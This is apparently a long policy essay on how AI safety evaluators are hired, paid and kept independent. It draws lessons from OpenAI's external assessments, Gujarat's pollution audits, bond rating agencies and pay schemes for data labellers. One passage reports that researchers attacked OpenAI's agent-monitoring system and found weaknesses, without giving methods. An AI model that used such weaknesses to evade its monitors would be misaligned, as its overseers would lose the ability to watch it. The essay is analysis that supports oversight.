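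Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and in many cases approves each member of their teams. OpenAI says that it developed the protocols with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and is glad the work is happening, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, their engagements are short, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

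Because of that last gap, none of the four assessments is an audit. They all examine models, or OpenAI's methods for testing and monitoring them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It may come closer to an audit because Transluce would receive information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Unlike the other three, Goodfire is a start-up that sells its technology to AI developers. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026 for more than $5bn, over four times its valuation that February. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had invested $1m in Goodfire in 2025.

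Anthropic's investment is probably too small to give it much influence over Goodfire. OpenAI's abandoned purchase is a bigger problem. Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI, their client, was recently willing to discuss paying them billions and might be again. That gives them a reason to keep OpenAI happy, even if no contract mentions a takeover. The danger is limited for now because the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own researchers, who want to hear about faults. It would grow if OpenAI began to cite Goodfire's findings as proof that its models were safe.

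### The October dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on what employees tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. An OpenAI spokesperson said they were fired for violating company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

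CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The article also reports that OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

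The two accounts may describe the same conduct, because an employee can break a rule on confidential information while helping an evaluator. The public evidence does not show which messages led to the dismissals, or whether other staff would also have been in breach under a stricter reading of the rules.

The effect on evaluators depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly to Apollo, they will say less, and Apollo will find it hard to tell whether a reassuring answer is sincere or given out of fear. After OpenAI announced its November agreements, all three dismissed researchers criticised the terms, saying they made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know more than most outsiders about how it deals with evaluators. Balesni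 recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there, two months or less after Altman had promised them access like an employee's.

### Deadlines, access and careers

A developer can weaken an evaluation by starting it late. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test what the model could do in biology. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

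Short deadlines also make it harder to assign blame. An evaluator that misses a fault after four days can truthfully say it ran out of time, and the developer can still truthfully say that an outsider tested the model. Disclosures like SecureBio's help because they let readers give the result less weight, but SecureBio still did not get the other sixteen days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, says evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power.

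The fear of losing access can affect what an evaluator writes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had admitted to her that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Her remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that evaluators feel this pressure, but it is second-hand, and she did not name an evaluator or a finding that anyone had toned down.

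People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a researcher at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022. Such moves can make evaluators reluctant to offend former colleagues or possible future employers, especially when a developer can pay far more than a non-profit. Barnes, however, told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. A rule against hiring developers' former staff would have excluded her, along with many of the few people who know how these systems work. Moves from evaluator to developer are probably the greater risk, because an evaluator who hopes for a job offer has a reason to be agreeable during the evaluation.

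The public may also learn late that a developer has paid for a test. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Most people learned of this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. Epoch later said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership sooner. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said it was holding some back and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the rest.

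None of this proves that the score was false, but some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying for them, and readers could not take the funding into account when they first saw the result. Epoch admitted that it should have pressed for the right to be open earlier. The confidentiality clause hurt Epoch's credibility more than the payment did, since OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want a difficult test and somebody had to pay for it.

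### What the rules say about fees and independence

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent"; the letter later passed 200 signatures. The signatories want evaluators that are not owned or governed by the leading AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and receive no payment or reward that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

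METR meets most of these conditions at Anthropic, but Anthropic can withhold or remove some information. Accenture has a practice with 30,000 trained staff, so it fails the condition on other business unless that practice counts as insignificant. The letter is not binding, and government rules are weaker in some respects.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the platform audits described earlier, has the most detailed rules on independence. The audits must take place at least once a year. The auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. In the twelve months before the audit, it must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to sell any for twelve months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and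 premises and answer its questions.

Article 37 does not cover AI models as such. If it did, its ban on other services might not apply to Accenture, which could argue that it sells consulting to its own clients, not to Anthropic, and that the consulting has nothing to do with the safety practices it evaluates. The open letter's wording is broader and would cover Accenture.

The same clause might exclude METR from some work. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of that monitoring. Under a strict reading of Article 37, the first exercise could count as a related service and disqualify METR for a year from auditing the same system. Unlike accounting, AI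 evaluation has very few firms that could step in, so a European-style ban could remove the best-qualified candidate.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which are private assessors. It lets them accept payment at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. Without the reference to market rates, a developer could reward a friendly evaluator with an inflated fee and never mention the result.

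A ban on result-based fees prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still give its next contract to a more lenient evaluator. Bauer-Kahan points out that evaluators across the field sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A registry could help buyers find evaluators, but it will help them find strict ones only if it includes information about the quality of their work.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that interprets "independent" loosely risks bad publicity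 but no penalty.

The **FRONTIER Act** would write testing requirements into American federal law. It has support from both parties in the House of Representatives, but it was still waiting for a committee vote when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for one in September 2026. A draft by Anthropic that leaked in October would have strengthened the bill in some ways and weakened it in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doubts that the draft was clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. Depending on its final wording, a federal act like this could override California's rules on evaluators' fees.

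Article 37 and the White House accord both let the developer or platform choose who checks it, and SB 813's clause on market-rate fees makes most sense if the developer does the hiring. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, considers this a flaw that bond ratings shared before the 2008 financial crisis, and proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund.

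Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it.

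Both could be right about different parts of the job. A law could require twenty business days of testing, private interviews with staff and publication of every redaction dispute, and an official could easily check whether a developer had complied. It would be much harder to write a law that made the developer's staff helpful, or made the evaluator look as hard on the twentieth day as on the first.

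## What happens when the party being checked pays the checker

Pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, routinely filed false reports despite rules that look strict. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to get an audit every year. Each plant chooses its own auditor and pays it directly. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, sample its waste water and chimney gas, and report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. They need relevant degrees and have to renew their certificates every two years. A firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm that files an inaccurate report.

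The low price of audits was the first sign of trouble. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, then worth roughly $480, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, a price at which an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples.

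### The Gujarat trial

Around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 473 plants needed this kind of audit. The researchers and the regulator used a lottery to put 233 of them under a new system and kept the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, using the same methods at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund began to pay auditors according to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

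Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for dust, and had put 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

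The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new terms applied. This rules out the explanation that the trial attracted more honest firms. It is also unlikely that auditors became honest because they were better off, since that would have affected their reports at all their plants. This is encouraging for AI, because a field with only a few hundred specialists can't easily replace its evaluators.

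### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues sent teams to measure emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

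The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made most of the cuts in pollution. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, the regulator cut off its power or threatened to close it in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Plants that could expect only a warning letter had little reason to spend money on filters.

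AI developers have less to fear from a truthful report than the Gujarat plants did, since in most places no official can stop a release over an evaluator's findings. If the Gujarat result carries over, independent evaluators would write more accurate reports, but unless someone could penalise developers, they would change their models much less than the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

### Which part of the package mattered

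Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing the work properly if nobody re-checked it. If auditors were re-checked but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable because plants would look for lenient auditors. If auditors were assigned to plants but the price was not regulated, they might be paid too little to take the samples.

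There are some clues about the separate effects, though none comes from the lottery. Auditors under the new system reported a jump in pollution of about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check reported more accurately, presumably because they had learned that re-checks could happen.

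Judging by the study's figures, accuracy pay seems to have been only part of the explanation. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing them. The highest and lowest rates of accuracy pay differed by only 17,500 rupees, so the bonus alone would not have covered the average auditor's extra costs. Auditors were also already reporting more pollution in the first year, when the fund paid them all the same rate. They probably feared that the regulator would exclude them from the scheme or withdraw their certificates if re-checks exposed them. If so, the re-checks worked mainly by making an old threat believable. The regulator had always been able to decertify dishonest auditors, but it had no routine way of identifying them.

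Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

The re-check is the most doubtful step in applying this to AI. A second chemist can sample the same chimney and expect a similar number, but a second AI evaluator can't repeat an open-ended search for attacks and expect similar results. The second evaluator can, however, check an attack that the first says succeeded.

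### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once sold their grades to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the intervening four years, both agencies graded many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

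Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it graded the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. According to Jiang and colleagues, the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

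A higher grade can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same change and concludes that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, once issuers paid them. Issuers may have given more information to an agency they were paying. But better information should lower some grades as well as raise others, and it doesn't easily explain why S&P was more generous only where it had more to gain. Agencies could have had better information and still favoured some issuers. A developer that hires an evaluator may likewise give it more access to its systems while hoping for a more favourable report.

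More recent evidence is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' result. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the grades that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The grades differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In the model of the evaluator's choice, having more business at stake corresponds to a larger B, the business an evaluator loses by reporting a defect.

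Investors are not a neutral source of money either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the investor client's position. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about having insurers or large customers, rather than developers, hire AI evaluators. An insurer that already covers a model, for example, would prefer that no evaluator publicly report that the model is dangerous.

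### A third agency enters

Fitch, the third large credit rating agency, gave fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that difference to study how Fitch's two older rivals responded to more competition.

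As Fitch grew, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades explained less of the differences in bond prices. S&P also became worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch had a small market share, companies with a poor grade from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one. When Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

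Becker and Milbourn offer reputation as one explanation. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and a new competitor reduces those profits. The same could happen in AI. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $10m of future profits to lose worked carefully, but it would no longer do so if new competitors halved that sum. Governments that want more AI evaluators therefore have a reason to first change who hires them.

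*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes part of this finding. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The paper concludes that competition did not inflate ratings, which fits the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations for extra business. But a stable average rating could still hide a loss of accuracy if an agency became too generous to some companies and too harsh to others. It is safer to say that competition failed to improve ratings than that it made them worse.

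### Adjusting the model's answer

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices called tranches, and the safest tranche is paid first. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a rating agency used a statistical model to work out how much of a CDO deserved AAA, the highest grade. The bank that put the CDO together wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept lower interest on it.

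Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. In an earlier draft, they put the average excess at 12.1%. The largest upward adjustments went to the CDOs that had done worst in the model. An agency may have good reasons to overrule its model, but the usual explanations accounted for little of this pattern, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

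An AI evaluator likewise has to use judgement after its tests produce a score, to decide whether the score is worrying. If the evaluator published the score with its reasons for discounting it, outsiders could later compare the adjustments with what happened, as Griffin and Tang did. A contract that lets the developer remove the score from the published report prevents that comparison.

Banks could also take a CDO to several agencies and use the highest rating, a practice known as rating shopping, which Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, the opposite of what should have happened if shopping were the whole problem. Each agency had also adjusted its results upwards when its competitor was using more lenient assumptions.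 The paper calls this loosening of standards to keep up with a competitor "catering". A developer that hires two evaluators may therefore get little extra assurance if both want its next contract.

Fees don't explain everything that went wrong. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) notes that more than 80% of tranches had grades from two or three agencies, which left issuers less room to shop for a better grade. It also notes that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded later than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. It treats the agencies' reliance on statistical models as one of the main causes. The models failed to allow for an economic slump that would make many borrowers default together. An agency with no financial stake in the result could have used the same model and made the same mistake. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund wouldn't prevent that kind of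 mistake either.

### When reputation is enough

Fees biased S&P's bond ratings in the 1970s by a fifth of a rating category, which looks modest compared with the false reports in Gujarat. S&P was still assessing bonds, while many Gujarat auditors seem to have sold reports without doing real audits. One likely reason is that investors knew the names of the two large rating agencies, while the 42 audit firms in the Gujarat sample competed largely on price for clients who wanted a cheap pass.

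Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants evidently wanted an accurate audit, perhaps because their owners needed to know whether the equipment worked. But there were too few of these plants to keep auditors honest in the rest of the market.

Duflo and colleagues think that reputation gives checkers better incentives when a market has only a few of them, and that recent American history shows reputation isn't sufficient without oversight. AI evaluation has few checkers, which helps, but users can't easily compare them because AI has no equivalent of the default records that eventually exposed the rating agencies. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after the Enron scandal, so its reputation did matter, but the prospect of losing that reputation hadn't been a strong enough deterrent beforehand.

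### Inspecting the auditors

In response to Enron and other accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed who supervised company auditors but not who hired them. The Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, reviews parts of their finished audits, investigates the firms and can fine them. Public companies and securities dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

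Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it.

The American system has a version of Gujarat's re-checks, but it doesn't assign auditors to clients or pay them from a central fund. In theory, the board's power to fine or ban auditors should still help, because it gives them something to lose. But an auditor who wants to keep a client has to weigh the risk of a penalty against the certain loss of the client's fees.

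The colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, so they could show that a number was false. An American inspector, who reads the auditor's file, can show that the auditor skipped a required step, but will find it harder to show that a well-documented conclusion is wrong. AI regulators will probably be tempted to copy the American method because it is cheaper and doesn't require access to the model.

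### Who should choose an AI evaluator

Reformers have drawn on these cases in several proposals for AI. The table compares them with Gujarat and with American company audits.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays the checker? | Who checks its work? | What does it lose by being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | Its certificate, in theory |
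| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central fund | Colleges repeat 20% of readings | Accuracy pay, and perhaps its place in the scheme |
| American company audits | The company | The company | Inspectors review parts of some audits | Fines or the right to audit |
| Voluntary assessment fund | The fund | The fund | A second reviewer | Future work from the fund |
| Compulsory levy | An allocation committee | A fund administrator | An oversight body reviews some work, partly at random | Future assignments or its licence |
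| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The licensing body | Its licence |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10m to $50m per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

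This would reproduce the first half of the Gujarat system, assignment and central payment, but developers could leave. If one of four or five large contributors stopped paying after a harsh report, the fund would lose a big part of its income, so its managers would also have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130m into an irrevocable trust for the board to keep the money out of its own control, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

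Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay in advance, on a scale that reflects the size and difficulty of the work. A fund administrator would collect the money and hire the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't ask for a different one in the hope of a better result.

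An allocation committee would choose evaluators based on their plans for the work. Gujarat could assign auditors by lottery because any certified audit firm could collect waste water, but a test for dangerous biology needs a biologist. Developers can lobby a committee, though, but not a lottery. Kalkar and colleagues would give the committee's members fixed terms and make them withdraw when they had a conflict of interest. They would also allow rotation when several evaluators were qualified. A lottery among the qualified evaluators would be closer still to the Gujarat system, which worked.

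The plan for checking the evaluators is less like Gujarat's. A separate oversight body, with reviews modelled on the PCAOB's, would examine a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. It could make an evaluator redo poor work at its own expense or stop giving it assignments. The fund would also have a reserve for repeating tests, but the administrator would release the money only when there was documented evidence of a problem. In Gujarat the auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be repeated whether or not anybody was suspicious. An evaluator that writes careful but empty reports would attract no suspicion, so some of the reserve should pay for random repeats.

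Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying evaluators more for favourable results or for finding more failures. Gujarat's accuracy pay did neither, since it rewarded auditors for agreeing with the re-check. Copying that formula would be risky, though, because an evaluator who discovered a new attack would disagree with a second team that hadn't thought of it, and would look inaccurate. Rewarding findings that the second team could reproduce once it had the instructions would make more sense.

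A government could also make the final judgement itself. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. A company can't shop for a more lenient agency, and officials decide whether the drug is safe enough to sell. But the agency mainly reviews trials that the companies have run, so under this model someone would still have to produce trustworthy test results for AI. A public body may struggle to hire people who can do that work, because developers pay more than government salary caps allow.

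### The dispute over competing verifiers

Some reformers would still let developers choose who checks them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, promotes another. The government would set safety targets and license several independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers met them. Developers that volunteered and passed would get some protection from lawsuits. The verifiers would compete for clients, and supporters hope this competition would lead them to invent better tests.

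Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that credit rating agencies also had government approval. If an analyst refused to give a collateralised debt obligation the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give such grades would have lost market share immediately, while the penalties for giving them came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects independent verification organisations (IVOs) to meet the government's minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as they can. He also doubts that customers would insist on more, because some would prefer a verifier that didn't slow down new features.

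Supporters reply that the government can track outcomes and revoke a verifier's licence if the developers it approves fail to meet the targets. This gives even a small evaluator that can't pay for a disaster something to lose, because its whole business is at risk. Scholl thinks governments might not revoke a licence, since they have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms when there are so few. He notes that accountants who had worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

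The Gujarat trial points to a more basic weakness in the reply. Under the old system, the regulator could already revoke checkers' licences. Yet about 29% of readings were false, because the threat of losing a licence means little to a checker that expects nobody to repeat its work. Tracking outcomes helps when failures are frequent and easy to trace, as they might be with a customer service model that gives wrong refunds. It helps much less with rare disasters, because most careless verifiers would still have clean records when they renewed their licences.

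According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark's version has one advantage over Fathom's, which is that it would let verifiers impose penalties less severe than refusing to certify a developer. A verifier that can only refuse certification loses a client each time it penalizes one.

Scholl argues less convincingly that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Verifiers would stop competing for developers' favour, but they could still compete for pay tied to accuracy, as auditors did in Gujarat, or for assignments from an administrator who tracked the quality of their work. Whether they would invent better tests under those terms is unknown, because the Gujarat auditors only had to use existing methods honestly.

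American lawmakers are moving towards licensed verifiers but haven't settled how developers will be matched with them. Kalkar and colleagues report that California will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) but won't require developers to use one. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state selects up to five IVOs. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months.

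Each of these schemes could add random re-checks, even if developers kept choosing their own verifiers. The agency would need money for a second team and access to the version of the model that the first team tested. In Gujarat the typical re-check came ten days after the audit, when the plant was still burning the same fuel in the same boiler. An AI developer can change its model overnight, so the law would also have to require it to keep a copy of the tested version.

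## How data labellers are paid, and what that does to their work

Labels are easier to re-check than chimney emissions or AI models because the text doesn't change. A second worker can read the same two chatbot answers a year later and decide which is better. But re-checking a label takes about as long as producing it, so buyers check only some of the work and rely on pay schemes to encourage accuracy in the rest.

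### From developer to vendor to worker

Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor decide what labellers earn. The AI developer writes the instructions but has no contract with the labellers.

Workers may earn a fixed rate per task or an hourly wage, and either can come with a bonus for accuracy. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but it also pays people to be slow, and the vendor has to track their time.

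On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, buyers can reject work after seeing it. The worker then gets nothing, and her approval rating falls (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*). She can lose future jobs as a result, because buyers use the rating to choose workers. For example, Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, admitted only workers with at least 95% of their past work approved.

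As a last resort, platforms remove labellers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* quotes an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier. The user complained that people tried to cheat and then protested when they lost their accounts and pay.

### Why a rate per task rewards speed

In this invented example, a vendor pays 50 cents for each comparison of two chatbot answers. A careful worker needs three minutes per comparison, so she makes $10 an hour, the same as she could earn elsewhere. The vendor checks 5% of the comparisons and doesn't pay for any it finds wrong.

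| Way of working | Time per comparison | Wrong answers | Hourly pay if the vendor checks 5% | Hourly pay if the vendor checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 3 minutes | 10% | $9.95 | $9.00 |
| Skimming | 1 minute | 25% | $29.63 | $22.50 |
| Clicking at random | 15 seconds | 50% | $117.00 | $60.00 |

Even if the vendor checked every label and refused to pay for bad ones, a worker who clicked at random would lose half her pay per label but work twelve times as fast, so she would earn six times as much per hour as a careful worker. To discourage this, the vendor needs a penalty larger than the price of the bad label, or a bigger reward for good work.

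### Hidden test questions

Vendors can raise the stakes by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Let t be the share of questions that are tests, d the extra chance that a careless worker gets a test wrong, and s the value of the time she saves on each question. If the vendor charges a penalty P for each wrong test answer, carelessness costs her an average of tdP per question. Care therefore pays if

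P ≥ s/(td).

A labeller who clicks at random saves two and three-quarter minutes per comparison, worth about 46 cents at $10 an hour, but has an error rate 40 percentage points higher. If 5% of questions are tests, the penalty for a wrong test answer has to be about $23 to offset that gain, or 46 times the pay for a comparison. If 20% are tests, it has to be about $5.70.

Careful workers pay the penalty too. If 5% of questions are tests, a careful worker who gets 10% of them wrong loses an average of 11 cents per comparison, more than a fifth of her pay. If the vendor uses only tests with obvious answers, and she gets 2% of them wrong, the penalty can fall to about $19 and her average loss to 2 cents.

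*Golden Questions* reaches the same conclusion with a more general argument. It recommends tests that have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, it uses a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and picks the comparisons where the model's predictions are most confident.

The paper tried this on 90 workers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each worker made nine comparisons, including two tests, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both tests right. Half the workers had disguised tests, and the other half had tests with open instructions on which answer to choose. With disguised tests, workers who passed got 92.2% of the other comparisons right and those who failed got 81.1%. With open instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

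Disguised tests therefore seem better at identifying careful workers, though the groups were small. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anybody more careful, because all 90 workers could earn it.

Adding tests also helps less than one might expect, because more tests make the result more predictable, so workers can ease off until they are just above the pass mark. *Golden Questions* proves that under a pass-or-fail bonus, the buyer's loss from being unable to see how hard workers try shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of tests. By that formula, going from 100 tests to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

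### Paying only for a perfect score

Shah and Zhou point out that crowdsourcing platforms generally let buyers pay bonuses but not impose fines. A $19 bonus for each correct test answer would give labellers the same incentive as a $19 fine for each wrong one. But it would cost the vendor an extra 94 cents, on average, per careful comparison, and random clickers would collect an average of 48 cents per comparison.

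Vendors spend less if they pay by the batch, and only when the worker gets every test right. Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons includes five tests with obvious answers. A careful worker passes all five 90% of the time, and someone clicking at random does so about 3% of the time. If the vendor replaces its rate of 50 cents per comparison with $55 for each batch that passes, careful workers still average about $50 a batch, while random clickers average $1.72.

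But one careful worker in ten now does five hours' work without pay. The scheme doesn't stop skimming either. Someone who skims might get 90% of the obvious tests right, pass 59% of batches and average $32 for 100 minutes' work, almost twice the careful worker's hourly rate. Tests easy enough to be fair to careful workers may be too easy to catch skimmers.

Shah and Zhou's scheme is also close to all-or-nothing, but it lets workers admit that they don't know. In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents and depends on three hidden test questions. Each correct answer doubles it, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. Giving an answer that has probability p of being right multiplies a worker's expected pay by 2p, so she should answer only if she is more than 50% sure.

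The buyer can set a different confidence threshold, T, by multiplying the reward by 1/T for each correct answer. With T at 75%, each correct answer raises the reward by a third. On a question with two options, a guess is right half the time, so T has to be above 50% to give labellers a reason to skip.

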